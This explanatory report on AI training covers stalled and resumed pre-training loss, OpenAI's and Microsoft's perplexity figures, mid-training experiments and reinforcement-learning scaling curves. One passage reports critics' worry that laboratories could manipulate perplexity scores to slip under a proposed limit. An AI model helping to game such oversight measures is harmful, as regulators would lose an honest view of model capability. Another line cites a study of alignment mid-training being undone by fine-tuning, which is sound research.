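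Finally, developers could use the same chips more productively for reinforcement learning, which offered comparable gains on top of an existing base model for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pre-training "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Overall progress therefore sped up while pre-training stalled, which is evidence against the idea that developers had run out of options.

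The last three explanations imply that the pause was temporary and that pre-training gains would return once chips became plentiful, large models became cheaper to run and reinforcement learning became expensive. Epoch's researchers expected reinforcement learning to become expensive soon, because companies could not sustain the growth in post-training compute for much more than a year. They also expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. If returns had run out, the next large runs would have disappointed too.

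### Google's claim about Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, a year after the leaks about its predecessor. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed the model's gains to improvements in both pre-training and post-training. He said that the pre-training gain from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any the team had seen, and that he saw no sign of a limit.

His claim contradicts the idea that returns had run out, and he was in a position to know. But he was also promoting a new product, and Google gave no loss figures that outsiders could check. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (uncertainty range 151.5 to 158.4), but that score reflects the finished model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from pre-training.

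Vinyals also did not separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. In an interview with Dwarkesh that same month, Sutskever mentioned rumours that Gemini 3 used a new pre-training method. If the rumours were true, Gemini 3 is evidence that pre-training can still improve, but it remains unclear whether adding chips alone would have been enough.

### OpenAI's figures

A year later, OpenAI published the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards on its held-out code. Pachocki chose this code because OpenAI relies most on results on it to judge its progress.

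Microsoft then ran its own model, MAI-2, on the same code with OpenAI's permission and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the result was directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, and that it was in the same range as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
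| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | close to MAI-2 | about 44% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The mathematics model's gain of seven percentage points over GPT-4 took more than three years, and it compounds with each token in a passage. A difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15 over 100 tokens, and e^15 is about 3.3 million. On average, the later model therefore gives a 100-token stretch of OpenAI's code a probability about 3.3 million times higher than GPT-4 does.

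Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor, and the comparison is mathematically exact. A program that uses a model's predictions can store each token in a number of bits equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. That averages 1.31 bits per token for GPT-4 and 1.10 for the later model, so a million tokens of code would take up about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4 and 137 with the later model. The GPT-4.5 team also thought of pre-training as compression and preferred loss to benchmark scores as a guide, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

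The blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model had a lower loss still.

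In this series, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4, and better than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released many months later. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026 after the decline had resumed. GPT-4.5's weak reception among users seemed to prove that scaling was over, but it reflects post-training, price and competition more than a failure of pre-training. These results also fit Ord's milder claim, since he never denied that loss would keep falling.

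Feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, the released model with the lowest loss, was also mostly negative, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Users said it solved extremely hard problems but complained that it struggled to work out what they wanted. Negative feedback is therefore a poor measure of a base model's quality.

OpenAI credits the 2026 decline in loss to its long-term investments in research and compute, and a small part of it to automation. AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If loss followed the line that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to the period since February 2026, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier pace. The recent line covers less than a year, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

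### Loss by date and loss by compute

OpenAI's chart shows that pre-training loss is still falling. It plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether loss is falling as fast as a scaling law predicts.

A flat line on such a chart can be what the scaling law predicts. If Ord's figure is right, OpenAI's leading model in early 2026 had used only about twice GPT-4's total training compute, and part of that went into reinforcement learning. The Chinchilla formula predicts only a small drop in loss from so little additional pre-training compute. Several products can also share a base model, so a new name on the chart doesn't always mean a new pre-training run.

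Three years of better methods didn't lower the loss, probably because OpenAI used much of that progress to make its models cheaper to run. A laboratory that can reach the same loss with half the compute can build either a better model or a smaller one, and OpenAI had good reason to build a smaller one because its user base was growing rapidly.

The steep part of the line is just as hard to interpret, because nobody knows the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code. The table shows how much compute the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken if methods had not improved since GPT-4. It uses the rate from the corrected Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to different text, so the figures are only illustrative.

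| Assumed floor | GPT-4's loss above it | Later model's loss above it | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 125 times |

If the floor is at 0.30, a modest increase in compute explains the whole fall. If it is at 0.65, compute would have had to grow more than a hundredfold to produce the fall alone, so most of it must have come from better methods. OpenAI's numbers are compatible with both floors, so no one can use them to show that the law has held or that it has failed.

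Microsoft's model is slightly more informative, because the size of its training run is public. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the company pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. This is almost certainly the model Microsoft tested on OpenAI's code. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts.

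Nvidia rates each of these chips at about eight times the speed of the A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4. At that speed, the run would have taken about twice GPT-4's compute, or about four times if Microsoft used a faster, less precise number format. GPT-5.2 used a similar amount and its loss was still close to GPT-4's, so compute is unlikely to explain why MAI-2 did so much better. Microsoft credits efficiency, and TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that the model's pre-training was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base.

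The recovery in pre-training probably came in large part from better methods and data. It is good evidence that pre-training has not reached its limit, but weaker evidence that buying more chips would have been enough on its own.

### How far to trust the measurement

Ord worries that the long flat stretch and sudden drop in OpenAI's curve are artefacts of how the company measured it. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. The tokenizer is an obvious possible cause. OpenAI's vocabulary has grown from 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 to about 200,000, according to *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer*, and it roughly doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

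Token counts can make a large difference to the score. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* counted the tokens that several model families need for the same sample of Wikipedia text. Meta's Llama 3 needed 288,768, and Mistral's Mixtral needed 328,704, or 13.8 per cent more. If OpenAI had switched to a tokenizer that produced 13.8 per cent more tokens, a score of 0.91 would have fallen to 0.80 without any improvement in the model.

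But OpenAI's known tokenizer change, to a larger vocabulary, would have the opposite effect. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its models after GPT-4 look worse than they should, and they improved more than the flat stretch suggests. The same mistake can't explain the 2026 decline, which began long after the change. For tokenization to explain that decline, OpenAI would have had to change tokenizers again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

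Suleyman suggests that laboratories report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total number of bits by the text's length in bytes, a length that is the same for every tokenizer. Reporting it would remove this doubt from OpenAI's series and make companies easier to compare.

The choice of code as the test text is a more serious weakness. Coding has become one of the main uses of AI, and a developer who puts more code into the training mix will get a lower loss on code, perhaps with a higher loss on prose. Raschka cites the share of code in the mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pre-training. Some of the fall in loss may therefore come from a change in OpenAI's training mix. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The same problem could affect later models if the mix kept changing. A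 second curve for ordinary prose would show how general the improvement is.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. This matters less than it seems because every model is tested on the same code. An unusually predictable file lowers all the scores, but the differences between models remain. The size matters more if the set happens to contain a few kinds of code that newer models were trained on heavily.

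Microsoft also trained a model that scored well below GPT-4, which makes a simple error in OpenAI's own measurements less likely. Microsoft's result can't show that the gain extends beyond OpenAI's code, and the two companies are not fully independent because Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

Other critics are more concerned with how people will use perplexity scores. Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports. A model can score well by predicting a common mistake that appears in the test text. Larsen and colleagues worry that companies could manipulate their scores if laboratories agree to OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity. A company could switch to a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, or add data that worsens the score without making the model much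 less capable. Neither tactic would have made sense before the proposal, when OpenAI was trying to lower perplexity.

However, OpenAI chose when to publish the series. It did so when the curve was falling steeply, to argue for limits on development. No other leading laboratory has released its full series, and one company's curve is weak evidence about the whole industry, even if every point on it is correct.

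### What money, chips and power allow next

The world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or about fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Ord estimates that pre-training runs grew less than threefold a year. Pre-training runs have therefore used a shrinking share of the total, with the rest going to customers, experiments and reinforcement learning.

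You estimates that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require fivefold annual growth, which he considers ambitious but possibly feasible. At threefold annual growth, a hundredfold step takes more than four years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that step would come in mid-2027, and he independently expected the first clear run of 10^27 FLOP no earlier than 2027. Some people believe xAI got there first with Grok 4, but other estimates put that run closer to 10^26 FLOP.

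The final training run is only a small part of the cost of a model. Microsoft's 16,000 chips ran for a total of 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $58 million at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. But Second Thoughts says that a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars, and that only five companies have been able to afford one, three of which got little for their money.

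Much of the difference goes into experiments. A laboratory tests many training recipes at small scale before it commits to a long run, because a flaw in the recipe would waste months of work by tens of thousands of chips. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said companies want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they make the large bet. A laboratory also has a reason to wait if its researchers expect to find a recipe that is twice as efficient within the year, since a run started today would use twice as much compute for the same result.

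In late 2024, leading models cost as much as $100 million to train, and Amodei thought the cost could reach $100 billion within a few years. Companies have been spending on that scale, but on whole data centres rather than single training runs. In 2025, Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres, Alphabet raised its capital spending plan to $85 billion, and OpenAI signed deals that could commit it to more than $1 trillion.

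Electrical power determines how large a training site can be. The largest campuses built for a single AI company in 2026, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, draw about one gigawatt. According to one forecast, models trained on two-gigawatt systems between 2028 and 2030 could use 900 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, compared with perhaps 8 to 15 times for models trained on 2024 hardware. Developers could then finally make a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

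Text could become scarce at about the same time. GPT-4's training compute is usually estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run 900 times larger would use nearly 2 × 10^28. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would need about 250 trillion tokens, well over half of the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. A developer could still make the run with repeated and synthetic text, but would have little text left for the next one.

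A further step would also be harder to fund. In the same forecast, pre-training compute grows more slowly after 2030 unless an AI company earns about $1 trillion a year. Even with that revenue, chip factories would need years to expand, so the next step might not come until the mid-2030s.

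## What mid-training adds

Mid-training needs far less text than pre-training, which matters if good new text runs short. It raises scores in mathematics and code, and in several experiments it made later reinforcement learning much more effective.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "mid-training" to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. Some researchers use it to mean training on longer documents, others a final stretch of pre-training on better text, and Dwarkesh uses it to mean practice environments for reinforcement learning.

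### How the stage works

Mid-training starts when pre-training ends, usually after the learning rate has dropped to a fraction of its peak. The training data now has a smaller share of ordinary web text and a larger share of mathematics, code, questions with answers, and reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that can include false starts and checks.

The learning rate then falls further. For a model with 3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues held it at 0.00002 for 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, then lowered it to a tenth of that over another 20 billion tokens. They included more worked solutions in this last stage because text has a stronger effect on a model's behaviour while the learning rate is falling.

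Developers usually train models on long documents in a separate phase. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Training with a long window is expensive, so most developers lengthen it only near the end of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports little agreement on how to do this. Llama 3.1 went through this phase before mid-training, and Qwen 2.5 went through it afterwards. The phase used under 20 billion tokens for some models and 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1.

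The benefit of mid-training may depend on whether it comes before or after a model's long-document phase. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied the same mid-training to a 3-billion-parameter model at both points. The version mid-trained after the phase solved 23.6 per cent of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 10.0 per cent for the version mid-trained before it. But the later version also started from a base model with more training, which could explain the difference.

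### Olmo 3 before and after

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can follow every step. The larger model has 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Tokens | Time | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion | about 45 days | Web pages, code, scientific PDFs |
| Mid-training | 100 billion, in each of two runs | 1.5 days | Selected and synthetic text |
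| Long-context training | 100 billion | 1 day | One-third long documents, two-thirds mid-training text |

The two mid-training runs differed only in their random seed. The team averaged the parameters of the two resulting models, and the averaged model scored higher in mathematics than either of them.

About 32 per cent of the mid-training mix was web pages and PDFs, which stop the model from drifting too far from its earlier training. Code made up 20 per cent, mathematics 19 per cent, questions and answers 14 per cent, reasoning traces 8 per cent, and instructions with responses 6 per cent. More than half of the mix was synthetic. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation's specialised mix, which concentrated on mathematics.

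The team chose the datasets through small trials. It trained a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This comparison separates the effect of the data from the effect of extra training at a falling learning rate. In a smaller trial of the same kind, new reasoning traces raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 18.4 to 26.8 per cent. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 7.9 to 19.5 per cent, while the MMLU score fell from 55.2 to 53.7.

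The next table gives average scores on groups of benchmarks for both sizes of Olmo 3.

| Benchmarks | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after | 32B after long-context training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
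| Written answers | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

The smaller model scored 23.5 in mathematics after pre-training on 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training on 1.7 per cent as many tokens raised that score by 36 points.

Some of that gain probably doesn't extend to mathematics in general, because the model practised on problems similar to the test questions. For one data source, the team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. The team did remove actual benchmark questions after finding entire test sets in existing public datasets. This lowered scores substantially on some benchmarks, but the model did better on GSM8K with the cleaned data, even though that test set had leaked completely.

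The mix also involves trade-offs. A version with more mathematics, code and reasoning traces scored higher than the final mix in mathematics (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on the non-science multiple-choice questions (69.6 against 77.4). Including reasoning traces and instructions, however, raised the average in every group of benchmarks, and mathematics rose most, from 43.1 to 48.7.

### Effects on reinforcement learning

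Wang and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning on mathematics problems greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B but barely helped Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama model typically produced an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

One research team mid-trained Llama in runs of 20 billion tokens, changing one ingredient per run, and then applied reinforcement learning. The quality of the mathematical web text mattered most, with one collection leading to large gains after reinforcement learning and another to only marginal ones. Long reasoning traces helped further but made the reinforcement learning unstable until the team raised the maximum answer length in steps. After mid-training on the full recipe of about 220 billion tokens and then reinforcement learning, the best 3-billion-parameter version performed on par with Qwen2.5-3B.

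Runwal and colleagues mid-trained seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens each. The table shows the average across code, mathematics and science for the three models with the most complete results.

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 40.2 |
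| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

When the team skipped mid-training and applied reinforcement learning directly to Granite, the model finished about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 lower in code. Llama and Mistral stayed near zero on AIME throughout.

The explanation may be that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and all problems are equally hard. At its original AIME success rate of 0.05 per cent, Llama would solve fewer than one problem in 100 at least once. At its rate after mid-training, 16.45 per cent, it would solve about 94 in 100 at least once. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the second figure is too high, but the difference would still be large.

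The choice of mid-training data also matters more than the choice of reinforcement learning problems. When Runwal and colleagues added science text to Granite's mid-training and left the reinforcement learning unchanged, the model's final score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 35.5 to 52.9. Adding science problems to the reinforcement learning instead raised the score only to 35.7.

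Mid-training changed more than 90 per cent of the parameters by at least 1 per cent, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5 per cent of them by that much. Reinforcement learning made changes of about the same size whether or not mid-training came first, but the results were much better when it did. This fits the idea that mid-training supplies abilities that reinforcement learning then strengthens. Runwal and colleagues caution that they haven't established the causal mechanism.

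### The three stages under a fixed budget

In these comparisons, the mid-trained models received more training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this advantage by fixing the total compute for mid-training and reinforcement learning. They also controlled all the training data by pre-training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, each of which took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve.

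To compare the costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

T ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of practice problems, r is the number of attempts at each problem (6 in this study), and L is the length of each attempt (2,048 tokens). One practice problem therefore takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

The best way to split the training budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on how hard the problems were. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, a single attempt was most likely to succeed when 20 per cent of the budget went to reinforcement learning and the rest to mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, giving 80 per cent to reinforcement learning worked better. On these hardest problems, using both stages beat reinforcement learning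 alone by 10.8 per cent.

Pre-training limited both. In another experiment, half of the reinforcement learning problems had a setting that was rare or absent in pre-training, as if a model trained on problems about zoos had to solve problems about schools. When simple problems in the second setting made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1 per cent, the model did not learn to solve harder ones. When they made up 1 per cent, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. So later stages can greatly extend what a model learns from a few early examples, but in this experiment they could not make up for having almost none.

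The design makes cause and effect unusually clear, but the models are tiny and were trained only on arithmetic problems. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for a model trained on text from across the web.

### Forgetting

Training on a new mix of data can damage older abilities. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite on passages of up to 8,192 tokens. Its score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell from 59.1 to 6.5 for texts of 128,000 tokens, although it improved slightly for short ones. The team then averaged the parameters of the base model (weighted 15 per cent) and the mid-trained model (85 per cent), and trained the result briefly on long documents. This raised the score to 42.2. General abilities declined less, but the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, dropped from 75.0 to 69.5 on a standard set of general benchmarks.

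Mid-training can also weaken skills a model already has. Olmo 3's long-context phase lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 8 points. Developers limit such losses by keeping material from earlier training in the mix. In an early Olmo test, a mix with two-thirds long documents lowered scores on shorter tasks by 2.5 points, while a mix with one-third lowered them by 0.8.

Post-training can also undo the effects of mid-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used mid-training to give models a motive rather than a skill, and the motive was to follow a charter. Most of the benefit disappeared when 10% of the later fine-tuning examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured a rival motive.

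### Saturation and the lack of a formula

The evidence on whether more mid-training keeps helping is mixed. Runwal and colleagues varied the number of mid-training tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics average was 26.3 before mid-training, 40.2 after 10 billion tokens, 42.1 after 16 billion and 42.4 after 31 billion. The mathematics gains seem to level off at around 15 billion tokens, at least for that model and data mix. Its code score fell from 9.6 to 7.6 over the same range.

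But they took these scores before any reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared versions of Llama with 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. Before reinforcement learning, the 70- and 100-billion-token versions scored about the same, which also looks like saturation, but after it the 100-billion-token version was better. A developer who stopped mid-training when the base model's scores levelled off would have missed this gain.

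These studies compare a few budgets but don't fit a scaling law. A useful law would have to take the starting model, the number of mid-training tokens and the kind of text, and predict the score after reinforcement learning. The Chinchilla formula isn't enough, because it describes models trained from scratch on one kind of text. Without such a law, nobody can say how well a mid-training run should have gone.

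The supply of suitable text may also be a limit. Wang and colleagues trained their model roughly twice on a 74-billion-token collection of refined mathematical web text, for a total of about 145 billion tokens. That is well short of the point where repetition stops helping. The best reasoning data was much scarcer, and one of their main collections of it had about 1 billion tokens.

Developers can also improve the mix without making it larger. The Olmo team tested successive versions of its 100-billion-token mix, and the mathematics score rose from 47.4 with the first to 57.1 with the fifth. Only the fifth excluded leaked benchmark questions, so the real improvement was probably larger.

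### From small models to the frontier

The experiments that combine mid-training with reinforcement learning use models of up to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues report mathematics scores for three open model families in two sizes each, which hint at the effect of scale. For Apertus, the scores cover the final two phases of training, about 3 trillion tokens.

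| Family | Smaller model | Errors removed | Larger model | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B, 32B) | 23.5 to 59.8 | 47% | 48.4 to 69.7 | 41% |
| OLMo 2 (7B, 32B) | 12.7 to 41.7 | 33% | 33.2 to 53.9 | 31% |
| Apertus (8B, 70B) | 19.2 to 29.3 | 13% | 34.2 to 40.6 | 10% |

In each family, the larger model gained fewer points, mostly because it started with a higher score. Its errors fell by almost as large a share as the smaller model's, so the benefit does not seem to disappear as models get larger, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

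Stronger base models may need mid-training less. Nemotron-H, which probably saw more mathematics in pre-training, made moderate progress on AIME from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek achieved strong reasoning by applying reinforcement learning directly to its much larger V3 base model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), supervised mid-training lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base, perhaps because Alibaba had already trained it on similar material. Adding a round of reinforcement learning during mid-training raised the model's average accuracy from 35.7 to 36.6 per cent.

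The Olmo team used reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Wang and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek's models. Part of the gain in these experiments therefore comes from copying a stronger model, which the laboratory with the strongest model can't do. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) suggests an alternative. Before reinforcement learning, its models trained on solutions they had generated themselves using several strategies. With 64 attempts per problem, they solved 48.1 per cent of problems at least once, compared with 44.2 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. That gain is much smaller than those in the studies that used a stronger model's traces, though the models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

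## How reinforcement learning scales after pre-training

Researchers had published scaling laws for pre-training by 2020, but they published nothing comparable for reinforcement learning on language models until the autumn of 2025, when developers were already spending heavily on it. The studies since then find that success rates rise predictably with compute towards a limit, and that larger models and better training recipes raise that limit.

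### One training step

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the model received 48 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, 768 in all. An attempt could contain up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution. A program then checked each final answer and gave a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.

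How an attempt changes the model depends on its reward relative to the other attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average reward is −0.5, so each passing attempt is 1.5 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.5 below it. This difference is called the attempt's advantage. The training program changes the parameters to make the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The slightly changed model then attempts the next 48 problems.

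The program doesn't identify which parts of a passing attempt were good, so training reinforces detours and lucky guesses along with sound reasoning. Training still works because sound steps appear more often in attempts that pass than in attempts that fail, so on average they are reinforced over many attempts.

### Why each attempt teaches so little

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the parameters don't change. The model learns nothing, despite the compute used on up to 224,000 tokens. The table shows how often a group of 16 contains both passes and failures, the only case in which the model learns. It also shows the maximum information, in bits, that a single pass or fail can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

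| Chance that an attempt passes | Groups of 16 with both outcomes | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.47 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 15% | 0.08 |

Even in the best case, the model writes thousands of tokens to earn one bit. In pre-training, every token comes with the right answer.

Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty. Khatri and colleagues left out groups of attempts that all earned the same reward, and permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it 90 per cent of the time. Both changes improved the final pass rate. Mid-training helps with problems that are too hard, by raising success rates that were close to zero.

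Another option is to score the steps within an attempt. This gives more frequent feedback, but the scoring models also use compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts that compute as part of the training budget, which could otherwise go toward a larger model, more attempts or more updates.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the pass rate grows with compute. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) They held back 1,000 of their roughly 53,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model make 16 attempts at each of these. After a fast initial rise, the pass rate followed this formula:

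R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the efficiency exponent, which sets how steeply the curve rises.

As an example, an invented model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. The last column shows a power law that passes through the first two points of the model's S-curve but has no ceiling. Under this power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by the same factor.

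| GPU-hours | S-curve | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.450 | – | 0.450 |
| 100,000 | 0.573 | 0.123 | 0.573 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.597 | 0.024 | 0.668 |

A developer with measurements only at 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell whether the power law or the S-curve applied. The next tenfold increase would take another 900,000 GPU-hours, which would be worthwhile under the power law but would add about two percentage points under the S-curve.

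In pre-training, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 34 per cent of a model's remaining distance to the floor of the Chinchilla law. On the invented S-curve, the tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 hours removes 82 per cent of the distance to the ceiling. A given recipe for reinforcement learning therefore gets close to its ceiling much sooner, so it is more important to know where that ceiling is.

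### The 100,000-hour test

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula in their longest run, on the 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate stayed close to the prediction, and the fitted ceiling was 0.645.

A power law fitted to the same first half, leaving out the earliest 1,500 hours, predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0, meaning the model would solve every problem. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours instead, the power law predicted 0.74, while the S-curve still predicted 0.645. The two formulas become the same close to the ceiling, so a power law fitted to late enough data also gives the right limit, but only after the developer has paid for most of the run.

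This is good evidence for the S-curve, but the test covered only one doubling of compute, when the curve was already flattening. On the invented curve above, the same doubling raises the pass rate from 0.550 to 0.573, a gain only slightly larger than the 0.02 error margin Khatri and colleagues give for their ceilings. They ran a more demanding test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. They fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours of training, and it continued to fit up to 45,000 hours.

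Both runs were small by industrial standards. Microsoft used about 146 times as many hours on the same type of chip to pre-train MAI-Base-2.

### Ceilings that move

About 35 per cent of attempts would still fail at the performance ceiling fitted to the 8-billion-parameter model. It is unclear how much of that limit is due to reinforcement learning in general.

The performance a model can reach through reinforcement learning depends largely on the details of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues compared their recipe, ScaleRL, with DAPO, a published recipe for training Qwen2.5, and with recipes from DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax. Each approached a different performance ceiling, and ScaleRL's was the highest in this comparison, at 0.61.

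Computing the model's last layer with more digits by itself raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Laboratories use one program to write the attempts and another to update the model. Because the programs round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the updates. The extra digits removed most of the harm. Rounding had caused the lower ceiling, but anyone who had seen only the earlier curve might have concluded that reinforcement learning stops working at 0.52.

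Three other changes raised the ceiling and slowed early progress or made each step more expensive:

- **Longer attempts.** Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens led to lower scores at first and higher ones later. It also uses more run-time compute, which Ord treats as a rival way to buy the same gains.
- **Larger batches.** More problems per step made for slower learning and a better final result.
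- **A larger model.** Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

Other popular choices, such as how to average the errors or how to order the problems, mostly changed how fast the model learned. When the researchers removed a single component from the finished recipe, the performance ceiling barely changed, so several components probably protect against the same failures.

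Some methods that did best in short runs did worse in long ones, much like the 2020 advice on model size. To choose between methods, Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to each one's early results and compare the projected ceilings. This doesn't help when a recipe breaks down later, as their own starting recipe did after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

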